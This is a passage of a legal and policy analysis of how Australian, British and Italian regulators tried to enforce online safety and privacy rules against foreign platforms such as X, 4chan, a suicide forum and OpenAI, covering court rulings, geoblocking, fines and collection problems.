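To keep the injunction, eSafety had to show that it had a prima facie (sufficiently arguable) case for the permanent order it wanted, and that the benefits of a temporary order outweighed the burdens. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Kennett decided several points in eSafety's favour but ultimately found against it.

X first challenged the notice itself, arguing that the official who issued it should not have considered that politicians and police had called the stabbing terrorism. Kennett agreed that the label was probably irrelevant to how the board would classify the video. But the official could also decide whether to issue a notice at all, and the label might matter to that decision because terrorists could use such footage to recruit or intimidate. X also argued that nobody could reasonably place the video in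 class 1. Kennett thought this was debatable and left it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where X had already challenged the notice.

Under the Act, material is removed once no user in Australia can access it. X had blocked users by IP address, but Kennett found nothing in the Act to suggest that Parliament cared how people connected to the internet. He held that "in Australia" covered everyone physically in the country, including people using VPNs, so X's geoblock did not meet the Act's definition of removal.

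However, X only had to take reasonable steps towards that result. Kennett accepted that deleting the posts would have been reasonable in the sense that X could easily have justified it. Other platforms had deleted them, and deletion would not have broken American law. But he held that the test under the Act is whether it is reasonable to require a company to take a step. That may depend on the expense, the technical difficulty, the time allowed and the interests of other people, who in this case were X's users in the rest of the world.

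Under the principle of comity between states, Australian courts presume that Parliament does not intend its laws to govern matters that properly belong to another country. On eSafety's reading, an Australian official could decide what people everywhere were allowed to see on X. Kennett said that each country's own government would normally decide that for its people. The Act expressly covers conduct abroad, so X could not excuse a failure to take a reasonable step because it occurred in the United States, but that provision does not determine which steps are reasonable. To overcome the presumption, Parliament would have needed to say clearly that it was giving eSafety a power over foreign viewers, and it had not done so.

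Kennett added that he would have refused the extension even if eSafety had shown a prima facie case. The injunction affected millions of people with no connection to the dispute, and the video remained available on other sites, though it was harder to find there. Both sides' experts on American law agreed that a US court would not enforce the order. Kennett said that courts rightly hesitate to make orders they cannot enforce, because doing so may bring justice into disrepute. He responded to the suggestion that the injunction might still educate or deter X by saying that the company's "amenability to education and deterrence" was open to doubt.

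The ruling leaves a gap if Parliament wanted to keep class 1 material from everyone in Australia, because anyone with a VPN can avoid the block. Neither side disputed that only worldwide removal would achieve that aim. X had also removed material worldwide before. eSafety pointed out that X had told the European Commission that it "globally deleted 40,000 items of content" after reports of illegality. The usual objection to worldwide removal is that if Australia may set the rules for the whole internet, governments with worse motives may too. Kennett mentioned this concern but did not base his decision on it, because his task was to interpret the Act. Britain's online safety law mostly avoids the problem because it gives Ofcom no power over how people outside the UK use a service.

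Kennett held that the notice did not require the worldwide block eSafety was asking for, but he did not hold that X's geoblock satisfied the notice. He ruled over a weekend, after an urgent hearing, and his view would not have bound the judge at a trial.

### Why eSafety withdrew

On 5 June 2024, about three weeks after the ruling, eSafety's lawyers filed a one-sentence *Notice of Discontinuance* (2024) that ended "the whole of the proceeding", including eSafety's claims for an injunction and a financial penalty. Kennett had left open the possibility of a penalty, saying that an unenforceable injunction was not in itself a reason to let X escape accountability. But if worldwide removal was not a reasonable step, eSafety would have had to identify another step that X should have taken, such as a better block.

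Inman Grant said publicly that she had weighed "multiple considerations, including litigation across multiple cases" and wanted to consolidate the matter in the tribunal. Two linked Federal Court cases over the Twitter questionnaire were indeed already under way, and the tribunal was going to examine the same removal notice that was before Kennett. It could also reconsider whether the video belonged in class 1, which the court could not do. But the tribunal's task was to review the notice, not to make X obey it.

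The eSafety Commissioner's statement mentioned neither money nor the ruling of 13 May. Cost may still have mattered. The party that discontinues a case must normally pay the other side's costs unless the parties agree or the court orders otherwise, so withdrawing carried a cost, but a full trial would have put more money at risk. The ruling better explains the withdrawal, because it had exposed the weakness of eSafety's main argument, and losing at trial would have turned a provisional view of the removal power into a firmer precedent. The US government has since objected to foreign online safety laws, but nothing in the record links such pressure to this withdrawal.

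The outcome in the tribunal supports this reading. In June Inman Grant had welcomed a "thorough and independent merits review" of her decision, but the two sides later agreed on orders that resolved the case without a contested ruling. eSafety announced the orders without disclosing their terms. It said it would rather wait for the government's response to a review of the Act than use this case to test how the Act fits with the film classification system.

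Ending the tribunal case early may have been sensible. Australia designed the classification system to guide people choosing films and games, and this case would have tested it on 11 seconds of footage in which the knife is not clearly visible. Kennett had said it was "certainly arguable" that the violence was not long, detailed or powerful enough for the board to refuse classification. But eSafety had now avoided a final decision twice. If its main purpose in June had been to concentrate on the tribunal case, it would probably have fought that case to the end.

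X had defeated the demand for worldwide removal and could keep showing the posts to people abroad. It presented the withdrawal as a victory for free speech, but Kennett had decided the case on the meaning of "reasonable". He acknowledged the controversy over free expression without finding that X or its users had a right to show the video. His reasoning would apply equally to material that no free speech campaigner would defend. X had also agreed to block the posts for most people in Australia before eSafety dropped its demand for a worldwide block.

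### The questions Twitter had to answer

The other case began more than a year earlier. Under the Online Safety Act, the responsible minister can set "basic online safety expectations" for social media services, such as taking reasonable steps to keep users safe and limiting access to certain material. A court cannot enforce these expectations directly, because under section 45(4) they create no enforceable duty. But the Commissioner can require a company to report on whether it has met them, and a court can penalise a company that does not answer as fully as it can.

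On 22 February 2023 eSafety sent Twitter, Inc. 31 questions, most with several parts, about child sexual exploitation and abuse on its service. Twitter had to report back by 29 March, covering roughly the previous year. eSafety had confirmed with Twitter beforehand that it was addressing the right company. On 15 March Twitter, Inc., a Delaware company, merged into X Corp, a Nevada company, and ceased to exist.

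On the due date, eSafety received a report described as Twitter, Inc.'s response. Twitter, Inc. had merged into X Corp. two weeks earlier and no longer existed. eSafety asked about missing and incomplete answers on 6 April. On 20 April, X's lawyers told eSafety about the merger for the first time and said that all of Twitter's "assets, liabilities, rights, etc." had passed to X Corp. X supplied further answers on 5 May.

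In October 2023 eSafety issued an infringement notice for A$610,500, or A$16,500 for each day that the answers were late. An infringement notice lets a company end a dispute cheaply. If the company pays, it does not admit liability, and the regulator cannot then take it to court for a penalty. X asked eSafety to withdraw the notice or cut the total to A$16,500. X still acknowledged then that it had to comply with eSafety's notices requiring answers, and said that it had done so. When eSafety refused, X did not pay, and on 10 November it sued. In December eSafety brought its own case for a penalty, which had to wait for the outcome of X's case.

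### X's argument about the merger

X now claimed that it had never been required to answer eSafety's notice. The Act requires "a person" to comply with a notice given to the provider of a service, and X argued that this person had to be the provider that was given the notice. eSafety had given its notice to Twitter, Inc., which no longer existed, and had not given one to X Corp.

X's fallback argument relied on Nevada law, under which a company that survives a merger takes on all the "liabilities" of the company it absorbs. X said that "liabilities" meant debts and other obligations to pay money, not a duty to answer a regulator's questions.

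Justice Wheelahan rejected both arguments in the Federal Court of Australia's *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (October 2024). An Australian statute required him to determine X's legal status under the law of the place where it was incorporated. He therefore had to decide how a Nevada court would interpret "liabilities", and he heard from two American lawyers.

X's expert, Scott Bogatz of Las Vegas, said that the word covered only money. He relied partly on Nevada's gambling laws, under which a casino licence does not pass automatically to a new company in a merger. He reasoned that if regulatory rights do not transfer, regulatory duties should not either. Wheelahan found this unpersuasive because gambling has its own rules and no connection with the case. He preferred the evidence of Alexander Pyle, a Boston lawyer who had handled more than 100 mergers. Pyle thought that the law was meant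 to stop obligations from disappearing when companies merge. An earlier version had referred to "restrictions, disabilities and duties", and the judge saw no sign that the shorter modern wording was meant to change the law so much.

AAP's *X Corp loses court challenge over child abuse notice* reports that, after the ruling, Inman Grant said X's argument could have set a "concerning precedent". Her concern was reasonable, because if the argument had succeeded, a foreign company could have escaped an Australian investigation by reorganising itself on paper, without changing its owner or its product.

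On appeal, X's barrister argued that Twitter, Inc. had "ceased to exist" and that eSafety should have sent a new notice (The Nightly, *Elon Musk’s X Corp loses Australian legal fight against eSafety Commissioner*). Three judges dismissed the appeal on 31 July 2025 (Sinha, 2025, *X loses appeal against Australia's online-safety regulator*). They rejected every ground and ordered X to pay eSafety's costs (eSafety, *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*).

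### The agreed penalty

The appeal established that X had to answer eSafety's questions but left open whether its answers were adequate. The two sides settled that issue on 21 May 2026 in the Federal Court of Australia case *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026). X admitted that it had ignored five questions or parts of questions that it could have answered by the deadline, and that it had answered 25 others less fully than it could have. It agreed to a penalty of A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs in the penalty case and X's two failed challenges.

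An Australian court does not have to accept an agreed penalty, so Wheelahan had to be satisfied that the figure was appropriate. He accepted a small reduction from the maximum of A$687,500 because the breach had lasted only until 5 May 2023, the notice was the first of its kind that Twitter had received, and the answers took considerable time and resources to prepare. He also saw value in avoiding a trial. The Act requires a company to answer only "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so", and the parties could have argued at length over what X had been capable of.

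The settlement has more substance than many. X admitted the breach, the court declared it, and the amount exceeded the infringement notice that X had refused to pay in 2023. X had 45 days to pay, and no payment had been reported by early December. Wheelahan said that a penalty near the maximum would deter a company of X's size and not be "simply a cost of doing business". That is optimistic, because the Act's maximum of A$687,500 is little for a global platform to risk, especially if it can delay paying for three years.

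### Why the second case succeeded

The two cases differ mainly in what eSafety asked the court to do. Telling an Australian official how X detects abuse material does not change what a user in Canada can see, so the request did not conflict with another country's authority. Comity had limited what Kennett could order X to do abroad, but foreign law helped eSafety in the case before Wheelahan, who relied on Nevada's merger law to hold X to Twitter's duty.

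The breach was also easier to prove because eSafety could compare its questions with X's replies and see what was missing, without inspecting X's systems. Australia's privacy regulator, by contrast, could not check Clearview's compliance without knowing whose faces were in the database.

Australia had no more power to compel X in the questionnaire case than in the stabbing video case, because American courts would be no more willing to collect an Australian penalty than to enforce Kennett's injunction. X chose to defend the questionnaire case in Australia and agreed to the final order, so the outcome does not show what eSafety could have done if X had refused to pay. Resources do not explain the difference between the cases either, because eSafety spent far longer on the questionnaire than on the video.

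eSafety might have done better with a narrower claim in the Wakeley case. It proposed four versions of its permanent injunction, from deleting the posts to keeping them out of search results, and every version would have affected users worldwide. The regulator could instead have asked for an order that X maintain the Australian block or make it harder to avoid. Foreign governments would have had little reason to object, and Kennett's broad reading of "in Australia" would have helped. But eSafety would have had to accept that some people would still get around the block.

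Removal notices are also open to challenge, whether or not the company is foreign, because they depend on an official's judgement of a particular piece of content, and a tribunal may disagree. In July 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal set aside a different removal notice in a case brought by X and one of its users, Christopher Elston. The case concerned the Act's rules on cyber-abuse, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Review Tribunal issued ruling in cyber-abuse classification under Online Safety Act*.

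eSafety has had trouble with informal requests too. It once sent X an alert asking whether a post by a user named Baumgarten broke X's own rules, and the tribunal held that it could review the alert as if it were a formal decision. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), three judges dismissed eSafety's appeal.

eSafety has defended its power to ask questions more successfully. X challenged another reporting notice, from March 2024, arguing partly that the Commissioner had no power to ask questions. According to eSafety, the tribunal found that she did have that power but must frame her questions by reference to the safety expectations.

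A regulator can therefore realistically enforce a duty to answer questions against a foreign company that stays in its market. The duty is modest, however, because a company could satisfy it by accurately reporting that it does little about abuse material. X supplied its further answers in May 2023, before anyone had gone to court, so the litigation produced a penalty and a precedent but no additional answers. The court has kept the answers confidential because they could help offenders evade X's detection systems.

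### X's win over the messaging standard

In August 2026 X won a case of its own, a limited defeat for Australian regulation. The Act provides for two kinds of detailed rules for online companies, codes and standards. Industry bodies draft codes, which eSafety registers if they offer adequate safeguards. eSafety can write a standard itself in limited circumstances, such as when a draft code is inadequate. Social media services have had a code on the most harmful material since December 2023. eSafety rejected the industry's draft code for "relevant electronic services", a category that includes email, messaging and online games, and wrote a standard for them that took effect in December 2024.

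eSafety said that the messaging standard applied to X because X lets its users message one another. An early draft of the standard exempted services whose main function fitted another code better. eSafety deleted that exemption before finalising the standard because, according to an internal email of May 2024, it wanted to stop "forum shopping", meaning companies choosing whichever rules suited them. Information Age reports that platforms see the standard as more burdensome in some ways than the social media code, and that breaches could carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million. That is 72 times the maximum penalty in the questionnaire case.

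X sued in May 2025. Justice Raper of the Federal Court of Australia held in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026) that a service cannot be both a social media service and a relevant electronic service. The Act defines a social media service by its "sole or primary purpose", which she took as a way to place services with overlapping features in one category. She noted that Parliament knew social media sites included messaging when it passed the Act. If messaging were enough to make them relevant electronic services too, the two categories would overlap enormously. Companies might also face conflicting standards, which the Act has no means of resolving.

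eSafety objected that companies would be able to pick their own category. Raper answered that a service's category is an objective question for the law, not a choice for the company. She declared that the standard "does not apply" to X in relation to its provision of the X service, and went no further:

- She did not decide whether the standard was valid. X had asked her to strike it down if her answer on the categories went the other way, so the question did not arise.
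- She did not decide whether eSafety had consulted properly before removing the exemption.
- She did not question Australia's authority over X, which accepted that it was a social media service under the Act and that the social media code applied to it.
- She made no order on costs, because X had not asked for one.

An Australian company with the same features could have won on the same argument, so the case is little guide to how hard foreign firms are to regulate. eSafety has other ways to impose stricter rules on X. Raper noted that eSafety could write a standard for social media services, but it would first have to find the existing code deficient and give the industry time to fix it. The government could also change the categories through legislative rules.

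eSafety said after the ruling that the standard "remains valid and enforceable" and that it was considering its next steps. No appeal had been reported by early December. It was already using the standard against another foreign platform. In July 2026 it took Telegram to court, alleging that the messaging service had failed to detect and remove known terrorist material, including footage of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shooting. The penalties could reach A$54.6 million, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026). That case was still running in November, when a judge ordered that some of the people involved be identified only by pseudonyms, as Carolino (2026) reported in *Federal Court grants pseudonym orders in eSafety case against Telegram*.

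## Britain's online safety regulator, 4chan and a suicide forum

X kept serving Australians during its disputes with eSafety and defended itself in Australian courts. Ofcom's early cases under Britain's Online Safety Act mostly involved smaller services, many of which had no assets in Britain to seize. One of these services, a suicide forum run from the United States, blocked British users but did not pay its fine. Another, the US-run discussion site 4chan, neither blocked British users nor paid its fine, and it sued Ofcom in Washington.

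### The forum's geoblock

In 2025 the forum, which Ofcom does not name, became the first service the regulator investigated under the Act. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, has linked the forum to more than 130 deaths in the UK, and several coroners have cited it in their reports.

A provider can comply with the Act by making its service safer for British users or by geoblocking the whole site, which Ofcom accepts as an alternative. The forum chose a geoblock and changed it several times during the investigation, but Ofcom found that the changes were ineffective or that the forum applied them inconsistently. For example, registered users in Britain could still log in without a VPN.

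In May 2026 Ofcom decided that the provider had not taken proportionate measures to keep British users away from illegal suicide content. It fined the provider £950,000, ordered it to comply and warned that it was preparing to ask a court to block the site. The forum then closed the login gap.

On 20 July Ofcom (2026) announced that the vast majority of British users could no longer reach the forum and that "all possible legal routes" under the Act were exhausted. A very small number of registered users could still get in without a VPN, for technical reasons that the provider did not seem to have caused. The provider had not paid the fine by the 12 June deadline.

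### Why Ofcom could not get a blocking order

Ofcom's main tool against an uncooperative foreign site is a set of court orders called business disruption measures, which require payment, advertising or internet companies to stop serving the site or to block access to it. These orders are useful because British internet providers must obey British courts, even if the site's owner can ignore them.

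The forum's improved geoblock put these orders out of reach, for reasons that Ofcom set out in July:

1. The Act covers how a service operates in the UK or affects users there. It does not let Ofcom regulate a site's use by the rest of the world.
2. Once a geoblock is effective, the provider is no longer breaking its duties to British users, even though the illegal material stays online for everyone else.
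3. A court can order business disruption measures only if the breach is continuing. Evidence that the site poses a serious risk to people in Britain is not enough.
4. An unpaid fine is not a sufficient ground either.
5. Ofcom considered asking for a conditional order, which would have taken effect automatically if the forum lifted its geoblock. The Act has no procedure for one.

The Act makes some failures to comply a crime, but Ofcom said that this was not such a case.

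Ofcom also said it could not identify any further change that would materially improve the block without affecting users abroad. For instance, a site can refuse connections from known VPN servers, but that would also shut out people in other countries who use those servers. Unlike the Australian definition of removal in the Wakeley case, the duty the forum broke required only proportionate measures, so an imperfect geoblock could satisfy it.

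### Did Ofcom succeed?

Ofcom can fairly claim that it changed the forum's behaviour. The forum had ignored a large fine but fixed its geoblock after Ofcom told it about the planned court application, which suggests that the threat of a blocking order had some effect. Major search engines have also removed links to the site. Ofcom wrote to internet providers to confirm that its net neutrality rules, under which they should treat all traffic alike, do not stop them from using content filters to block suicide material. People could also have used VPNs to get around a court-ordered block, so it might have given most people in Britain little extra protection.

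However, the forum controls the geoblock and can switch it off at any time, whereas British internet providers would have controlled a court-ordered block. Ofcom says it will monitor the site and act quickly if that happens, but British users would have access again while Ofcom gathered evidence of a new breach and went to court.

The provider has also escaped punishment so far. Ofcom found that the provider knew about the illegal material, some of which had been on the site for years. The provider kept that material online for the rest of the world and has paid nothing. Other foreign sites could conclude that they can break the Act until Ofcom is about to go to court, then block British users and ignore the fine.

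By the test in the first section, Ofcom did not drop this case, because the forum is not free to serve British users as before. Ofcom largely achieved the protection that the Act allows, but it did little to deter other providers. It was limited both by the Act, which gave it no legal reach over the forum's users abroad, and by its inability to compel an American provider to pay.

### 4chan's refusal to answer

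4chan is an imageboard, a discussion site where users post pictures and comments. It says it has no presence, infrastructure or operations outside the United States. Ofcom claimed jurisdiction over the site based partly on 4chan's own marketing. According to the court opinion quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), 4chan claimed over 20 million unique visitors a month and told advertisers that more than 7% of its users were British. That would be about 1.4 million people, the site's largest national audience after the American one.

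Ofcom first sent 4chan an information notice on 14 April 2025, asking for the written record of its illegal content risk assessment, which the Act had required services to complete by 16 March. 4chan did not reply, and Ofcom opened an investigation on 10 June. In a second notice, Ofcom asked for the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, which it uses to work out the maximum fine. 4chan did not provide that either. When Ofcom sent a provisional decision in August, the company invoked the First Amendment, the US constitution's protection of free speech, and said Ofcom had not served its notices properly.

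On 13 October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring the two notices, plus £100 for each further day without an answer. Ofcom capped the daily penalty at 60 days, and 4chan ran up the full £6,000. The daily penalty gave 4chan little extra reason to answer, because the company was already refusing to pay the £20,000.

The investigation then moved on to 4chan's safety duties. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025, since updated), records three more fines, totalling £520,000, on 19 March 2026.

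| What 4chan failed to do | Fine | Further penalty for each day of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Use effective age checks to keep children from pornography | £450,000 | £500 |
| Carry out a suitable risk assessment for illegal content | £50,000 | £200 |
| Explain in its terms of service how it protects people from illegal content | £20,000 | £100 |

The company had until 2 April to comply. The daily penalties could then run until 1 June, adding up to about £48,000.

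4chan had not blocked British users, so its breach was continuing and Ofcom could ask a court for the kind of order it could not seek against the forum. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer who represents 4chan, wrote on 20 October that Ofcom might still seek one. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026) said his client had "already priced that in". He argued that a block would mean Britain was censoring its own people, which it had a sovereign right to do, whereas a fine was an attempt to censor an American company.

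Ofcom may have been cautious because it reserves these orders for the most serious cases. A block on 4chan would also cut off lawful discussion for many people.

### The suit in Washington

On 27 August 2025, 4chan and Lolcow LLC, which runs the forum Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in the federal district court in Washington. They in effect asked the court to declare that Ofcom could not enforce the Online Safety Act against them (Covington, *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability*, 2025). They argued that Ofcom's demands and threats of fines violated their constitutional rights.

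Ofcom replied that it had sovereign immunity. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, people cannot sue a foreign government or its agencies in American courts unless an exception applies. The two companies relied on the exception for commercial activity. Judge Rudolph Contreras rejected their argument because Ofcom had been regulating, which is not something a private business ordinarily does. He dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026.

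The companies had complained that this result would let Ofcom threaten Americans with fines and arrest while remaining immune itself. Contreras answered that Congress had chosen this and could change it, and that bills now before Congress would do so. He wrote that the companies were trying to "use American courts as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". They could still challenge Ofcom in Britain, or defend themselves in the United States if Ofcom tried to collect fines there.

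The ruling therefore left the main dispute open. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, notes that Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom's demands breached the First Amendment or whether an American court would enforce the fines. But Contreras did say that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US constitution, and that they do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties at all.

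Byrne treats these remarks as a warning that Ofcom would get a "very chilly reception". The remarks do not bind another court, and the first applies only if 4chan is right about the constitution. The second is a bigger problem for Ofcom because it rests on the general rule against enforcing foreign penalties, which applies whatever the content of the British law.

Ofcom won the right to continue its case in Britain without an American judge stopping it, but it was no closer to collecting the money. As of early December, the companies were not known to have appealed.

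### Ofcom's attempts to collect

Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that when Ofcom renewed its demand that 4chan pay the £520,000 and sent payment details, Byrne again replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster.

Ofcom says it has started work to recover the debt from every company that missed its payment deadline. If a company has no British assets, this may mean hiring private specialists or asking foreign law enforcement agencies to help find its owners and property. Some providers have deliberately made this harder by incorporating in places where the company register reveals little.

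Before it imposed the fines, Ofcom does not seem to have planned in detail how to collect them. In March 2026 someone asked it for any risk assessment or strategy document on collecting penalties from foreign firms without UK assets. Ofcom replied that it had none, nor any correspondence with government departments about the chances of collecting from 4chan. It did have legal advice on whether it could enforce such fines, but declined to release it.

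Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a House of Commons committee on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point where "we have to accept that we won’t be able to recover that money". Byrne called this an admission of defeat, but Dawes did not say that Ofcom had already given up on 4chan's fines.

### Fines and payments

Few of the companies that Ofcom has fined under the Act have paid. Oliver Griffiths, who runs its online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in a letter of 6 October that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Two providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total fined, including £80,000 from First Time Videos.

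Some press reports got these numbers wrong. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the political website Guido Fawkes as saying that companies had paid two of eleven fines, which confuses the number of fines with the number of providers. Guido Fawkes also reported that Dawes said four of the sites had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged.

Foreign firms and firms that do not say where they are owe most of the money. Between April 2025 and June 2026 Ofcom fined nine such companies a total of £6.1 million, excluding daily penalties. In August Ofcom refused to say how much it had received from them. It cited the law that stops it disclosing information about particular businesses, although the request was only for totals or, failing that, broad ranges.

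Ofcom's *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026), which record the money it collects for the Treasury, list £1,112,000 in penalties received under "Online Safety" in the year to 31 March 2026, much more than the sum Griffiths gave. The accounts do not break this down by company or law, and the figure probably includes fines under Britain's older rules for video-sharing platforms. The same line shows £1,875,000 for the previous year, which ended only two weeks after the Act's duties on illegal content took effect. Griffiths's £135,000 is therefore a better guide to what Ofcom has collected under the Act.

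The accounts also show that Ofcom can generally collect its fines. It issued £47.2 million in penalties that year and received £47.1 million. Almost all the money came from postal and telecoms companies, which have customers and property in Britain. Ofcom's debt collectors presumably tried just as hard with 4chan, but they had nothing to seize.

### Staff and lawyers

The 4chan case used few of Ofcom's staff. Ofcom reported between 0.9 and 2.6 "FTE staff hours" a month from July 2025 to March 2026. It presumably meant that number of full-time equivalent (FTE) staff, since two or three hours a month could not have produced the decisions it issued. Over nine months, this comes to roughly eight to 23 months of one person's work, shared among policy, standards, legal and enforcement teams.

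Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Commons committee that the regulator had 450 people working on online safety. Even in its busiest month, the 4chan case occupied about 0.6% of them. That figure leaves out any outside lawyers, and Ofcom has refused to disclose what it spent on the suit in Washington. But a lack of staff does not explain why 4chan has not complied, because more officials could have written to the company more often without giving it any new reason to pay.

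Resources matter more across the whole regime. The government estimated that the Act would cover 100,000 providers, only 25,000 of them in the UK (Smith, 2026, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*). Cheshire said that Ofcom would need more people, particularly to enforce a planned ban on social media for under-16s.

The largest companies pose a different problem for Ofcom because they can field far more lawyers. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Cheshire said Ofcom had two lawyers in court that week against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. He added that Ofcom would not take a "stupid" level of risk in key legal cases. Griffiths thinks large firms, which usually have British assets, are more likely to pay their fines. But those firms can also afford to contest a fine before it becomes due.

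### Providers that complied

Several providers complied with the Act after Ofcom took action against them. Ofcom fined AVS Group, a pornography company, £1 million for lacking proper age checks on 18 websites. By 17 December 2025 the company had introduced new checks on every site in the investigation, according to Ofcom's *Enforcing the Online Safety Act* (2025). The fine was recent, so it plausibly prompted the change, although the company may already have been preparing the checks.

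In other cases, the fine is less likely to explain why the company changed. In May 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined Youngtek Solutions, which runs four pornography sites, £500,000 for lacking age checks and £100,000 for not answering a request for information. But the age-check breach lasted only from 25 July to 22 September 2025, so the company had fixed the problem eight months before the fine. Xgroovy, the pornography site in the first section, had introduced age checks by the time Ofcom (2026) announced its £730,000 fine that September. Some file-sharing services blocked British users after Ofcom began asking about their safety measures.

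Griffiths says the vast majority of the smaller services in Ofcom's early cases are based overseas, so these companies probably include foreign ones. They seem to have complied without paying. AVS, Youngtek and Xgroovy each owe far more than the £135,000 that Ofcom had received by 6 October, so none of them can be one of the two providers that had paid. Xgroovy's deadline may only just have passed, since the Act gives a company at least 28 days to pay.

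A fine can therefore be a poor measure of whether a case worked. A pornography company that earns money from British visitors has a reason to add age checks even if Ofcom cannot collect a fine from it, because a court could cut off its payments, advertising or audience if the breach continues. 4chan also uses its British audience to sell advertising, but it treats the case as a matter of constitutional principle. Defying Ofcom also costs it less than it would cost most companies because, according to Byrne, its American lawyers are working for free.

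Byrne provides some evidence that 4chan is unusual. He says Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. He has no interest in making Ofcom look effective, so the claim deserves some weight. But he may not know about every company that failed to reply.

### The powers Ofcom wants

Ofcom has asked for changes to the Act that would address both cases. Griffiths suggested that Parliament remove the need to prove a continuing breach, so that Ofcom could obtain an order in advance against a site that has blocked British users but could easily let them back in. With such an order against the forum, internet providers could block it as soon as it lifted its geoblock, without waiting for a new investigation.

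He also wants courts to be able to order business disruption measures over an unpaid fine alone. This would put most pressure on a company such as AVS, which has complied with the Act and still has British customers to lose. It would put less pressure on the forum, which has already given up most of its British audience. It would add little to Ofcom's powers against 4chan, which Ofcom can already ask a court to block.

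Griffiths also proposed making interim orders easier to obtain. At present Ofcom must show that a breach is likely and that the harm is too serious to wait for the end of its investigation. In practice this takes about as much evidence as a full order. He would let Ofcom apply in urgent cases once it had grounds to suspect a breach. A court would still decide whether to grant the order, though Byrne describes the proposal as a nearly unilateral power to block foreign websites.

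Griffiths suggested that Parliament might also let Ofcom itself order a provider to take urgent action, without going to court. Such an order could be useful against a large company with a British office. But against a site like 4chan, it would be no better than the existing notices, because it would still depend on the provider's willingness to obey.

Graham Smith, a British internet lawyer, warns against giving Ofcom a "litigation-proof cudgel". He argues that providers must be able to predict what the law requires of them, and that users' freedom of expression is at stake when platforms remove content to comply. An order that takes effect only if a site lifts its geoblock should meet the first concern, because the site would know what triggers it. A power to block a site on suspicion is harder to defend, particularly if most of its users' posts are lawful.

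## Italy loses its fine on OpenAI and hands over a case on Meta

Clearview and 4chan kept their staff and money out of reach of the regulators pursuing them. OpenAI instead set up an Irish company while Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was investigating ChatGPT. That made Ireland's regulator responsible for OpenAI, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine because the change had taken effect before the Garante imposed it.

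Three months later Italy's competition authority closed an investigation of Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp, after the European Commission had taken over the case. The next day the Commission ordered Meta to change its conduct. A Reuters headline had described the closure as the Italian authority dropping the case.

### One lead regulator for the EU

The one-stop-shop did not apply to Clearview because the firm had no establishment in the EU. Under that system, the authority in the country where a firm has its establishment leads the firm's cross-border cases. An establishment must carry on real activity through stable arrangements, so registering a company is not enough.

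The lead authority investigates and drafts the decision, and the other authorities concerned can object to the draft. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute. For example, the marketing news site PPC Land reports that eleven authorities objected to Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp in 2021. The EDPB required a much higher fine, and Ireland imposed one of €225 million.

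Lawyers call an authority's right to decide a case its competence. The GDPR can apply to a firm's conduct even if a particular national authority has no competence to enforce it.

### From the emergency order to the annulment

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, with no establishment in the EU |
| 20 March 2023 | A bug shows some users the titles of other users' conversations |
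| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates OpenAI Ireland |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante temporarily bans OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy |
| 11 April 2023 | The Garante suspends the ban and sets conditions |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally notifies OpenAI of the alleged breaches |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognises OpenAI Ireland as the firm's EU establishment |
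| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million and orders a six-month media campaign |
| 21 March 2025 | The court suspends the fine, on condition that OpenAI guarantees the full sum |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the decision (judgment 4153/2026) |
| 28 May 2026 | The court's full reasoning becomes public |

The emergency order of March 2023 worked quickly. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy, and on 6 and 7 April it offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that within weeks the company had introduced a privacy notice, a way for people to opt out of having their data used for training, and age verification. These changes were the most useful result of the Italian case, and they did not depend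 on the fine.

The rest of the case took much longer. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach to it, had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had told people too little about that use, and had launched ChatGPT without age checks. It also found that OpenAI had not run an information campaign the Garante ordered in April 2023.

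The Garante sent its formal notice only 20 days before the Irish recognition. OpenAI had already emailed its European users that the Irish company would take over its services on 15 February. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described this as an effort to "reduce regulatory friction". OpenAI had incorporated OpenAI Ireland four days after the data breach, but the court made no finding about its motives.

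The Garante continued its case, keeping its files on the breaches it considered finished and sending Ireland those on the breaches it considered ongoing. It made the fine public on 20 December 2024 (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*).

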